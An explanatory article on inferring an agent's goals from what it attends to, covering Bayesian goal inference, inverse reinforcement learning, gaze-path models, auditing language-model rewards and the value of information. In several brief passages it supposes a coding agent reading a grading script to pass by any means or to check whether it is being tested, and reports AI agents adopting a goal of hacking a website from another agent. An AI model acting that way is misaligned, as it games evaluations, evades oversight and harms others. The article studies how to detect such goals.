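# Inferring an agent's objectives from what it chooses to attend to

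## What does it mean to infer an objective from what an agent attends to?

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. An agent is anything that selects actions in response to its situation: a person, an animal, a computer program, a trained neural network. Its objective, or goal, is whatever its behaviour aims at, whether or not the agent is conscious. Most goal inference starts from actions that change the world, such as purchases, votes and chess moves. A narrower kind starts from what the agent looks at, opens, reads or tests before it changes anything. A shopper who reads the sugar content on every packet has bought nothing yet, but an onlooker can already make a fair guess about what she wants. The guess could be wrong, because she might be shopping for a diabetic friend or writing an article about food labels.

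### Acting on the world and learning about it

In *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, Kirsh and Maglio (1994) called an action pragmatic if its primary function is to bring the agent closer to its physical goal, and epistemic if its primary function is to improve the agent's own thinking, by saving memory, saving mental steps or making a mistake less likely. They needed the second category to explain how people play Tetris, a video game in which the player turns and shifts falling pieces to fill complete rows. Players turned pieces more often than placing them required, and sometimes began before the whole piece had come into view.

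Turning an emerging piece reveals its hidden squares 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner than waiting does, and Kirsh and Maglio argue that players turned pieces early for this reason. Their best evidence is which pieces the players turned. Players turned a piece more often when neither its visible part nor its column identified it. When only the column identified it, they turned it no more often than a piece whose identity was already clear. Yet in interviews no player reported having noticed that different pieces start in different columns, so the turns revealed that players were using information they could not have described.

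Classifying a single action is harder. Kirsh and Maglio concede that a turn which helps a Tetris player recognise a piece may also place it, making it difficult to say how much each purpose contributed. A deeper difficulty they raise is that the value of a rotation depends on what the player is computing at that instant, so an outsider cannot calculate it without knowing how the player thinks, as one could calculate the value of another price quotation to a rational shopper who remembers the earlier prices. An observer who wants to infer an agent's goal from where it looks therefore often needs some account of how the agent thinks.

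For goal inference, the category that matters is the *information-gathering action*, which is any action an agent takes in order to learn something. Kirsh and Maglio's category of epistemic actions differs slightly. They were concerned with ordinary physical actions and set aside the control of gaze, but looking and reading are both information-gathering actions. They also counted tying a string around a finger as epistemic, which is not information-gathering because nobody learns anything new by doing it.

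### Three things called attention

The word "attention" covers at least three different things in this field, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

*Observable attention* is what an outsider can see the agent look at, open, query or test. An eye tracker records it for people, and a command log records it for software. A *consideration set* is the options the agent weighs, which may be far fewer than those available to it. A diner who orders the fish may have compared it with the lamb and never turned to the page with the pasta. *Internal attention* is a mechanism in many neural networks, including current language models. At each step, the network combines information from different parts of its input, using numerical weights that set how much each part contributes. It computes these weights anew for every input, unlike the parameters, also called weights, that training adjusts.

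Evidence about one kind of attention is not automatically evidence about another. A coding agent might open a configuration file only because it is going through a folder in alphabetical order, and never use the contents in a decision. The same agent might consider deleting a failing test without having opened anything, because its training data included people who did that. Once a file's text is in the network's input, the network computes attention weights over that text whether or not the file matters to the task. A large weight on one line shows that the network drew heavily on that line at one point in its calculation, but not what it used the line for, let alone what the agent wants. Inferring one kind of attention from another takes an argument or an experiment, such as blanking out the file and checking whether the agent's next action changes.

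### Why the question arises for AI systems

People can often learn what ordinary software is for from its authors or its code, but they can't learn a trained model's objective this way. Its developers specify a reward, a number that scores behaviour during training, and the training process adjusts the network until it scores well, but this doesn't settle what the network ends up aiming at. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) notes that agents trained to maximise a reward often do not adopt that reward as their goal, especially once conditions differ from those in training. Agents can also acquire goals after training. Levine recounts that in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that this goal came from another AI agent rather than a person.

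Good behaviour does not reveal which objective an agent has, because several objectives can produce it. In a well-known case that *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises, researchers trained agents on a video game, CoinRun, in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agents learned to head right, not to seek the coin, but nobody could have seen this from their behaviour while the coin stayed put. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, where behaviour can distinguish two goals outside training but not during it.

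Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same ambiguity systematically. They trained small networks to reach an object of fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, in 8×8 mazes. If the maze contains only a red cross, a network that goes to red objects earns the same reward as one that goes to crosses. Brown and Young then placed each trained network in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, with 100 runs for each of 276 pairings. Shape generally mattered more than colour. They also gave each object a single score, fitted to three quarters of the pairings, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest. So the networks had preferences that nobody had specified, and these deserve to be called goals in the sense that they predicted what the networks would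 do in new situations.

Attention is appealing as evidence of an agent's objectives in large part because few people watching a deployed agent can build hundreds of test environments for it. Two coding agents may submit identical fixes after reading quite different files, and an observer might be able to tell their objectives apart from the files they read, but not from the fixes.

What an agent attends to might also mislead an observer about its objective. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe that there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. They told a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to steer through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through in every run. When they removed the door but left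 the key, now useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. An observer who saw only the detours could easily conclude that the model's objective was to collect keys. Arghal and colleagues treat the key as a distractor, which seems the better reading, since the model still reached the goal square in 98.9% of those runs. They also warn that judging by behaviour alone can be unreliable, because an agent that has a goal may fail to reach it for lack of skill, and an agent with a bad goal may behave well while that serves its purpose.

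### What makes a goal the right one to attribute

Philosophers were asking what it takes to attribute a goal long before anyone wanted to attribute one to a language model. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* recounts Donald Davidson's example of someone adding sage to a stew. A desire to improve the taste and a belief that sage will do it together explain the act. David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and having to work out his beliefs and desires from them. Two of his constraints are that the solution should have Karl believing and wanting roughly what we would in his place (charity), and that his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does (rationalization). Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, turned this idea into a method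 of prediction called the intentional stance. One treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act accordingly. If this reliably works, then on Dennett's view the thing really does have those beliefs and desires. He uses the example of a lectern to rule out trivial attributions. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, but this goal adds no predictive power because everybody already knew the lectern would stay put.

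When someone infers a goal from a log of files an agent opened, the goal may fit only because that person had already seen the log. If it also doesn't help predict which file the agent will open next, the explanation is no better than the story about the lectern.

The tradition gives limited help with discovering an agent's goals. Lewis is explicit that he is asking how the physical facts fix what Karl wants, not how anyone could find it out. Dennett allows that two rival interpretations of the same agent may be about equally good, though he thinks this is negligible in practice for human beings. Observers also start with a great deal of background knowledge about people and animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about most animals in most situations, while what drives language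 models, if anything, is in dispute. When an agent's goals and beliefs are both unknown, an observer can mistake a false belief for a strange goal. In Levine's example, a delivery drone with a harmless goal sets a pizza down on a motorway because its map is wrong.

### Bayes' rule for goals

Probability theory offers a way to keep the guesswork honest. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, treat the understanding of other people's actions as running a model of rational choice backwards. The forward model gives the chance that an agent with a certain goal would act in a certain way. Bayes' rule turns this round. For a candidate goal g and an observed choice c,

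P(g | c) ∝ P(g) × P(c | g).

P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the observer sees the choice. P(c | g) is the probability that an agent with that goal would make that choice. The observer multiplies the two for every candidate goal, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to one. These results are the posterior, the probability of each goal given the choice.

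Suppose a company gives a coding agent a program with a bug. The agent can open the specification, which describes what the program should do, or the source files, or the grading script that decides whether its repair passes. An observer thinks the agent's goal could be to fix the bug, to pass the grading script by any means, or to read everything. The agent opens the grading script first.

| Candidate goal | Prior | Chance of opening the grading script first | Product | Posterior |
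|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.0800 | 54% |
| Pass the grader by any means | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.0300 | 20% |
| Read everything | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.0375 | 25% |

The products add up to 0.1475, and dividing each by that total gives the last column, which falls short of 100% only because of rounding. The agent's choice to open this file first raises the probability that its goal is to pass the grader from 5% to about 20%, a large change for a single choice. Fixing the bug is still the more probable goal, because it began sixteen times as probable and the agent was only six times as likely to open the file first if it wanted to pass the grader. If the agent had opened anything else first, the same calculation would put fixing the bug at about 84% and passing the grader at about 2%, so not looking is also evidence, though it is weak here.

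Wanting to read everything has a respectable theory behind it, odd as it may seem. Levine contrasts two mathematical models of an agent. In one, the agent maximises expected utility and values information only for what it helps to achieve. In the other, which comes from theoretical neuroscience, the agent also values what it expects to learn. An agent of the second kind will open files partly because it has not opened them yet, so its browsing may reveal little about its other objectives.

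The conclusion depends mostly on the middle column of the table, which is also the hardest to fill in. *Temporally extended goal recognition in fully observable non-deterministic domain models* describes the usual way to calculate such a figure, which is to list the plans an agent with the goal might follow and add up the chance of the observation under each plan, weighted by how likely the agent is to follow it. An honest repairer might well open the grading script to learn what output format the tests expect. If the observer came to think that plan was common enough to raise the figure for fixing the bug from 0.10 to 0.30, the posterior for passing the grader would drop from 20% to about 10%, even though the agent's behaviour had not changed.

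The rule also divides all of the probability among the listed goals. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports a similar limit for its method, which infers the goals and beliefs of simulated agents from their paths but does not learn goals outside its predefined sets. If the coding agent opened the script to find out whether anyone was testing it, the three posteriors would still add up to one, and none of them would reveal that goal.

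## How does inverse reinforcement learning recover a reward from observed choices?

Bayes' rule needs the probability of the observed choice under each goal, which was a guess in the bug-fixing example. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) calculates this probability instead. An analyst models the agent's situation mathematically, assumes a reward function, works out what an agent with that reward would do, and compares this with what the agent did. IRL is the reverse of reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on a given reward.

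### The Markov decision process

Most IRL methods describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build it from four parts:

- S, the states, which are the situations the agent can be in.
- A, the actions open to it.
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.
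- γ, the discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts for γ times as much.

The reward function R then gives each state a number, R(s). A policy π picks an action in each state, and its value V^π(s) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. A related quantity scores a single action:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V^π(s′),

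where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is what the agent can expect if it takes action a once and follows π afterwards. A policy is optimal if it always picks an action with the highest Q. In IRL the analyst takes everything except R as known, observes the agent's behaviour and solves for R.

For a coding agent, a state might consist of the text of all the files plus a list of those the agent has opened so far, and opening a file would be an action. The analyst has to define the states and actions in advance, and these definitions limit what the method can find. If the agent avoids a folder because it loads slowly, and the analyst's model leaves out loading times, the recovered reward will instead penalize something the model does include, such as the contents of the files.

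### An agent that never errs

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with an agent whose policy is optimal. In no state, then, could it have done better by taking a different action. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into algebra. R(s) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, leaving, for every state s and every alternative action a,

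Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V^π(s′) ≥ Σ T(s, a, s′) V^π(s′).

For a fixed policy, V^π is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that depend only on T, γ and π. Each comparison is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and standard software can handle many of them at once.

Suppose an agent watches one of two screens, A and B, and can stay or switch at each step. It always leaves A for B and then stays at B. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, watching B forever is worth R(B) × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10R(B), and starting at A is worth R(A) + 9R(B). If these choices are optimal, then 10R(B) ≥ R(A) + 9R(B), which reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A). The behaviour therefore shows only that B's reward is at least as high as A's, however long the observer watches.

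A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the inequality, as it does in every such problem. Ng and Russell suggest choosing, from the many rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the alternatives. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this rule gives B a reward of 1 and A a reward of −1. A's negative reward comes entirely from the rule, so it is not evidence that the agent dislikes A as much as it likes B.

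The other difficulty comes from assuming that every choice is optimal. If the agent glances back at A even once, the only rewards that fit this assumption are those that value the two screens equally.

### Noisy rationality

Later methods usually allow for mistakes by assuming that better actions are more probable, but not certain. In the standard formula, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ):

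P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in s, and Q assumes that the agent acts optimally afterwards. Researchers call this noisy rationality, or Boltzmann rationality after the physicist whose formula for the energies of particles has the same shape. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. Ramachandran and Amir, who write α for β, describe it as the observer's degree of confidence in the agent's ability to choose well.

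The earlier coding agent example can show how β affects an inference. Suppose the agent can open either the specification or the grading script. If its goal is to fix the bug, opening the specification is worth 1 and opening the script is worth 0. If its goal is to pass the grader by any means, the values are reversed. As before, the observer starts out believing that the agent is sixteen times as likely to have the first goal as the second, and then sees it open the script.

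| | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of opening the file worth 1 | 73% | 99.3% |
| Chance of opening the file worth 0 | 27% | 0.7% |
| Factor by which the choice raises the odds of the grader goal | 2.7 | 148 |
| Posterior for the grader goal | 15% | 90% |

With β = 1, the observer concludes that the agent is probably honest and opened the script more or less by accident. With β = 5, the same click makes the observer 90% sure that the agent isn't honest, even though its behaviour is the same in both columns. An observer who sets β too high will treat stray clicks as deliberate, and one who sets it too low will learn very little even from a lot of evidence.

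The observer also cannot estimate β from the choices separately from the size of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged. The formula makes mistakes that lose more reward rarer, which suits an agent that is a little careless but not one with a false belief. The delivery drone with the wrong map, for example, makes the same serious mistake every time.

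### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir combine this formula with Bayes' rule. For a reward function R and a series of observed choices, in which the agent took action a₁ in state s₁, a₂ in s₂ and so on,

P(R | choices) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assigns a probability to every possible reward function instead of returning a single answer. The prior P(R) encodes what the analyst already knows. Someone who expects most states to be worth roughly nothing can use a prior that peaks at zero. A prior with peaks at both extremes better suits a problem with a definite goal, where a few states should be worth a lot and the rest little. Ng and Russell's method is a special case. If the agent is optimal and the analyst knows its entire policy, their answer is the most probable reward under one particular prior that peaks at zero.

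Computing the posterior is the expensive part, since every candidate reward calls for working out how an agent with that reward would behave. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, makes this cheaper by taking small steps:

1. Pick a reward function at random and compute its optimal policy.
2. Change the reward of one state slightly.
3. Check whether the old policy is still optimal, and if it isn't, repair it, which usually takes little work because the rewards have barely changed.
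4. Move to the new reward function with a probability that depends on how much better or worse it explains the choices, and otherwise stay put.
5. Repeat many times. The reward functions visited along the way form a sample from the posterior.

They tested the method on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of imperfect agent, one that stopped learning before reaching the optimal policy and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. On average, its estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm.

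They assume that the agent isn't exploring and that its policy doesn't change with what it has done or observed earlier. Both assumptions cause problems for anyone studying attention. An agent that has just read a file has little reason to read it again, so its behaviour in the same folder changes from one minute to the next. The analyst can fix this by adding what the agent has already seen to the state, as in the coding example above. But this quickly becomes computationally demanding, because even twenty files have more than a million combinations of opened and unopened.

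### Maximum-entropy IRL

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) scored whole routes instead of single turns to predict which routes taxi drivers take. They described each route by its *feature counts*, totals such as the miles of motorway or the number of left turns. A route's reward is a weighted sum of its feature counts, and the method has to find the weights, θ.

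The idea of matching feature counts comes from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If a model's routes contain on average as many left turns, motorway miles and so on as the drivers' routes, they must earn the same average reward, whatever weights the drivers give these features. Abbeel and Ng point out that their algorithm can therefore perform nearly as well as the expert, by the expert's own standard, without recovering the expert's reward. That is good news for someone building a robot driver, but a problem for someone who wants to know what the driver is after, because successful imitation doesn't show that the inferred reward is the right one.

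Many different sets of probabilities over routes would produce matching counts. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the counts allow, so that the model has no preferences beyond those in the data. This leads to a formula much like the one for noisy rationality, but for an entire route with feature counts f:

P(route) ∝ exp(θ · f).

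Fitting the weights is then a matter of repeated correction:

1. Average the feature counts of the routes the drivers took.
2. Start with any weights, and use the formula to give each possible route a probability.
3. Average the feature counts of the model's routes, weighted by those probabilities.
4. Compare the two averages, feature by feature. If the drivers make two left turns per trip and the model makes four, lower the weight on left turns.
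5. Repeat until the averages agree.

Scoring whole routes avoids a flaw in scoring one action at a time. Suppose three routes to a destination are equally good, and two of them share their first street. An agent that chooses at random between equally good streets will take the third route half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, even though it has no preference among the three. The route formula gives each route a probability of one third. An analyst using the action formula could mistake an effect of the street layout for a preference.

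Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They trained it on a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the other 7,403. On average, the model's most probable route overlapped with the driver's for 78.8% of the distance. A model based on single actions reached 77.3%. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route to their destination gave 72.4%, so most of the overlap came from knowing the destination, and the learned preferences added 6.4 percentage points.

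They also considered a taxi whose destination is unknown. For each candidate destination, the model adds the reward for the route so far to the reward for the rest of the trip, then compares the total with the reward for driving there sensibly from the start. In one example, a taxi heads west, which makes no sense for the three of five candidates that lie to the east. The other two lie in roughly the same direction, so their probabilities mostly reflect how often drivers went to each in the past.

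When the results of actions are uncertain, the 2008 method relies on an approximation. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, makes each action depend only on what has happened so far. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

### Eye movements as actions

None of these methods requires an action to change anything in the world, so an analyst can treat looking as an action. Two 2020 papers from Stony Brook University applied this idea to people searching photographs, using data on fixations, the pauses in which the eye rests on one spot before jumping to the next.

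Zelinsky, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Goal-directed Attention Control Using Inverse-Reinforcement Learning*, recorded people looking for either a microwave or a clock in 4,366 photographs, half of which contained the target, and kept 16,184 fixations for training. In their model, the state is a version of the photograph that is sharp where the eye has already rested and blurred elsewhere, and an action moves the gaze to one of 160 cells in a grid. They used generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains two networks against each other. One produces gaze paths, and the other estimates the probability that a given eye movement came from a person. The logarithm of that estimate is the first network's reward.

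For the test, 60 new people searched kitchen scenes that each contained both a microwave and a clock. Half looked for the microwave and half for the clock, so differences between the groups could not come from the pictures. People's first eye movement landed on the target 24% of the time, and they seldom looked at the other object, which served as the measure of chance. The model's fixations matched the overall pattern of human fixations about as well as one person's matched everyone else's. The model found the target within six eye movements slightly less often than people did. Both the model and people tended to look along worktops for microwaves and higher up the walls for clocks.

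Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Goal-directed Human Attention Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to 18 kinds of target with a dataset called COCO-Search18. Ten people each searched 6,202 photographs, making about 300,000 fixations. The researchers trained and tested the model on the roughly 100,000 fixations made while searching for a target that was present. They replaced the blurred photograph with maps of where the searcher might believe various objects to be, and sharpened the maps around each new fixation. They then compared the model with several simpler ones. The table gives two of their measures: how soon and how often the gaze reached the target within six fixations, and how closely the sequence of fixations resembled a person's.

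| Source of the gaze path | Reaching the target | Similarity to a person's path |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.20 | 0.490 |
| IRL | 4.51 | 0.422 |
| Object detector | 4.05 | 0.414 |
| Network trained to copy the next fixation | 3.89 | 0.409 |
| A person's path from a different photograph | 0.80 | 0.295 |

IRL scored highest on both measures, but its lead over the object detector on the second is tiny, and all three models score well below a second person. The detector uses only where the target appears to be, with no information about how people search. The target's apparent location therefore seems to account for most of what these models could predict about the order in which people look at things.

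The learned reward maps are more informative than the scores. When the target was a computer mouse, the model predicted a high reward for looking at the laptop. When the target was a car, it predicted a reward for looking at the other cars and almost none for looking at a conspicuous stop sign, although the stop sign's reward was high when it was the target. The "reward" in this method is only the second network's estimate of how human an eye movement looks. If the imitation became perfect, that network could not distinguish imitated eye movements from human ones, and the reward would be the same everywhere.

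The Stony Brook group later switched to transformer networks, the architecture behind current language models, and trained them directly to reproduce recorded gaze paths, without inferring a reward.

The important limitation for goal inference is that the target was specified in advance. Yang and colleagues gave it to the network as an input, and Zelinsky and colleagues learned a separate reward for each of their two targets. The models therefore show how a known goal guides looking. To infer an unknown goal, an observer would have to run such a model once for each candidate target, calculate how probable the observed gaze path is under each one, and apply Bayes' rule to those candidates.

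### Language models

Researchers have also used IRL to try to infer a language model's objective from the text it writes. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. A separate classifier's toxicity score for each output served as the true reward. The researchers then tried to recover this reward by comparing the models' outputs from before and after training. They assumed the reward was a weighted sum of the numbers the original model uses to represent a text, and looked for weights that scored the later outputs above the earlier ones.

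The recovered rewards classified 84% of test sentences correctly as toxic or not for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, slightly better than the true reward did. These scores measure how well the recovered rewards detect toxicity, not how closely they resemble the reward used in training, since a perfect copy would have scored exactly the same as the true reward. When the original training had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

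Retraining a model with the recovered reward is a better test. When Joselowitz and colleagues did this with a fresh copy of the smaller model, its rate of toxic completions fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the true reward. The two rewards also gave similar rates for the larger model, 22.3% with the recovered reward and 22.2% with the true one, but this proves little because the true reward had barely lowered the rate from 23.7%.

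The researchers' choice of examples also matters. In a preliminary demonstration, they used the trained model's non-toxic outputs as examples of good behaviour and the untrained model's toxic outputs as examples of bad behaviour. Almost any method applied to outputs sorted this way would indicate that the trained model had learned to avoid toxicity.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), who include several of the same researchers, use a Bayesian method in *The Alignment Auditor*. For each prompt, they take one completion from the trained model and one from the original. They apply the noisy-rationality formula to these two options, so the probability that the trained model's completion is preferred depends on the difference between the two completions' rewards. They divide the data into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

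The recovered reward correctly ranked the two completions by toxicity in 75% of pairs for a model with one billion parameters and 77% for one with eight billion. For helpfulness, it was correct in about 73% of pairs for both models. Guessing would be correct in 50%. Some of the errors may be unavoidable, because untrained models often write something harmless, which leaves little difference in toxicity between the two completions.

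The recovered reward failed in a more revealing way when used for training. With the reward inferred after one round of data, the model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And", which are harmless but useless. The reward had captured the absence of toxicity but not the need for the text to make sense. From the second round on, the model wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward.

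Bou and colleagues take the shrinking spread of their posterior as evidence that the objective is becoming less ambiguous. A cautious auditor might not trust a posterior just because it is narrow, and the numbers support that caution.

Five rounds produced a far narrower posterior than a single round but almost the same accuracy on pairs, 75% against 76%. A posterior can narrow around a wrong answer, particularly when the true objective isn't a weighted sum of the chosen features and so isn't among the candidates.

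The spread was more useful for spotting inputs on which the reward is unreliable. When the researchers planted irrelevant keywords in some prompts, the uncertainty of the recovered reward separated the affected outputs from clean ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A toxicity classifier scored below 0.6 on the same outputs.

In both language-model studies, the researchers knew the objective because they had trained it in, and they had a copy of the model from before that training. An outside auditor may have neither. Bou and colleagues also treat each completion as a single decision, with the prompt as the state and the whole text as the action. That is reasonable for short answers, but it cannot represent information-gathering actions such as opening a file, which earn no reward themselves and help the agent only by improving its later decisions.

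## What do the observations an agent pays for say about its goal?

Opening a file takes time that an agent could have used for something else. An agent that opens one anyway presumably expects the contents to help at least as much as that other use of its time. Its choice to look is therefore evidence of how much it has at stake, even before it acts on what it learns.

### The value of information

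The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do, by its own objective, if it makes an observation before acting. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, use a standard formula for an observation that reveals the true state with certainty. In simplified notation,

value of perfect information = E[max U(s, a)] − max E[U(s, a)].

U(s, a) is what the agent gets from action a if the true state is s. E averages over the states using the agent's own probabilities, and each maximum is over the available actions. The agent learns the state before choosing an action in the first term, but must choose without knowing it in the second. If the same action is best in every state, the difference is zero.

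Suppose two states are equally likely and the agent earns S if it correctly guesses which one holds. Without looking, it expects to earn S/2. A perfect look guarantees S, so the look is worth S/2. If the agent pays 3 for the look, S/2 must be at least 3, so S is at least 6. If it refuses a look at a price of 5, S is at most 10. These two decisions put S between 6 and 10 before the agent has guessed anything.

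To do this calculation, the observer must know what the agent believes before looking and how accurate the agent thinks the look is. The table shows what a payment of 3 implies under other assumptions.

| Agent's confidence in the likelier state | Accuracy of the look | Value of the look | What paying 3 implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | S/2 | S is at least 6 |
| 90% | 100% | S/10 | S is at least 30 |
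| 50% | 75% | S/4 | S is at least 12 |
| 90% | 75% | 0 | No stake explains it |

In the last row, the agent would still be 75% sure of its original guess after a look that contradicted it. The look can't change what the agent does, so the agent should pay nothing for it, however large the stake. An observer who sees the agent pay 3 anyway is wrong about the agent's beliefs, objective or rationality.

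The agent also has to be rational for the limits to hold exactly. Under the noisy-rationality formula with β = 1, an agent with a stake of 4 would pay 3 for a perfect look 27% of the time, even though the look is worth only 2 to it. An observer of such an agent needs to see several purchases and gets a posterior over stakes instead of firm limits.

We can't infer everything an agent has at stake from the price it pays for an observation. If a correct guess earns different amounts in the two states, a perfectly accurate observation is worth half of the smaller amount, because without it the agent would guess the state with the larger amount. If the agent pays 3, we can infer that both amounts are at least 6, but one of them could be 6,000. Agents with opposed goals may also need the same fact and pay the same price for it.

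### Acting on a belief

The guessing game has one look and one guess. For longer sequences, researchers use a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It adds to the Markov decision process a set of possible observations and the probability O(o | s, a) of each observation o, given the state and the action. As Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) explain in *Inverse Rational Control*, the agent never sees the state directly. It keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action and observation:

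b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s),

where the sum runs over the previous states s. If an agent starts at 50% and its looks are 75% accurate, one look moves it to 75% confidence. A second look that agrees moves it to 90%, and one that disagrees moves it back to 50%.

The belief summarises everything relevant that the agent has seen, so the analyst can treat the belief itself as the state. The value of an action is then

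Q(b, a) = Σ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σ P(o | b, a) max Q(b′, a′).

The first sum is the immediate reward, averaged over the states the agent thinks possible. The second is the value of acting well after each observation that might follow. Opening a file takes time, which lowers the first sum, but it can still be the best action because of the second. The drawback of this model is that it requires a lot of computation. Even with two states there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so Wu and colleagues have to divide the range of beliefs into bins.

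An observer trying to infer an agent's goal can't see what the agent believes. If a log records the text of every file a coding agent opened, the observer can at least calculate what an ideal reasoner would have believed at each step. With people and animals, part of the observation is hidden too, because noise in the senses affects what reaches the brain. The observer then has to average over everything the agent might have seen.

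### Inverse active sensing

Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020), in *Inverse Active Sensing*, apply this approach to decisions such as medical diagnosis. A doctor orders tests one at a time and can stop at any point to declare a diagnosis. A complication may end the process first, and its probability depends on both the disease and the test, since some tests are riskier than others. The doctor's loss for one patient is the sum of three parts:

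- **Accuracy.** A wrong diagnosis costs η_a(θ), where θ is the disease the patient really has.
- **Missed deadline.** A complication before the diagnosis costs η_b(θ).
- **Tests.** Each test λ costs η_c(λ) × c(λ), where c(λ) is its price.

The observer wants to recover the doctor's priorities, which are the three kinds of weight written η. A doctor who dreads missing a cancer has a large η_a for cancer, and one with a financial reason to prefer a scan has a small η_c for it.

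The best strategy minimises the expected loss. At each step, a doctor following it compares the expected loss from declaring the most suitable diagnosis now with the expected loss from ordering the best available test and carrying on, and stops as soon as declaring is no worse. How certain the doctor must be before stopping depends on the weights. In a simulated problem with three possible diagnoses, the optimal strategy required less certainty to declare the diagnosis that mattered most to catch than to declare either of the others.

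If the doctor continues testing, the best test balances what it would reveal in time to be useful against the risk of a complication and the cost of the test. Jarrett and van der Schaar call the first two considerations surprise and suspense. The doctor also learns from each step that passes without a complication, because diseases that often cause one become less likely.

A small example shows how to infer the weights from these rules. Suppose there is one disease, no deadline, and a perfect test that costs 0.12. Let w be the weight on missing the disease and 1 − w the weight on a false alarm. For a patient with a 20% chance of having the disease, the expected loss is 0.2w if the doctor declares her healthy and 0.8(1 − w) if he declares her ill. If he orders the test, both losses must be at least 0.12, so w lies between 0.60 and 0.85. If he then declares a patient with a 15% chance healthy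 without testing her, 0.15w is at most 0.12, which lowers the upper limit to 0.80. Patients with different risks therefore narrow the range more than identical patients could. Jarrett and van der Schaar likewise warn that a single starting belief for every patient may not vary enough to estimate the weights.

Their method replaces these hard limits with probabilities. For a candidate set of weights, it calculates the optimal strategy and the doctor's belief at every step of every recorded case. It then works like Bayesian IRL. It scores each test or diagnosis the doctor chose with the noisy-rationality formula, and samples from the posterior over the weights with an algorithm much like PolicyWalk.

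Jarrett and van der Schaar tested the method only on simulated doctors. One simulated doctor looked for conditions that could complicate surgery and weighted the two possible errors at 0.25 and 0.75. From 300 cases, the method produced a posterior that peaked at the true weights. They also simulated 300 cases from a hospital that secretly favoured one of two tests and 1,000 from hospitals that did not. The method assigned the favoured test a lower cost weight at the first hospital and gave the two tests about equal weights at the others.

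In both experiments, the simulated doctors followed the same model that the method assumes, which is the easiest case. In another experiment, the doctor looked only one step ahead and demanded more certainty for one diagnosis than for the other. The method treated this doctor as optimal and expressed the difference in certainty as a difference in how much each error mattered. Jarrett and van der Schaar accept this because they want to describe what a doctor in effect prioritises, whatever the reasoning. Predicting what the doctor will do in a different kind of case requires knowing more than these priorities.

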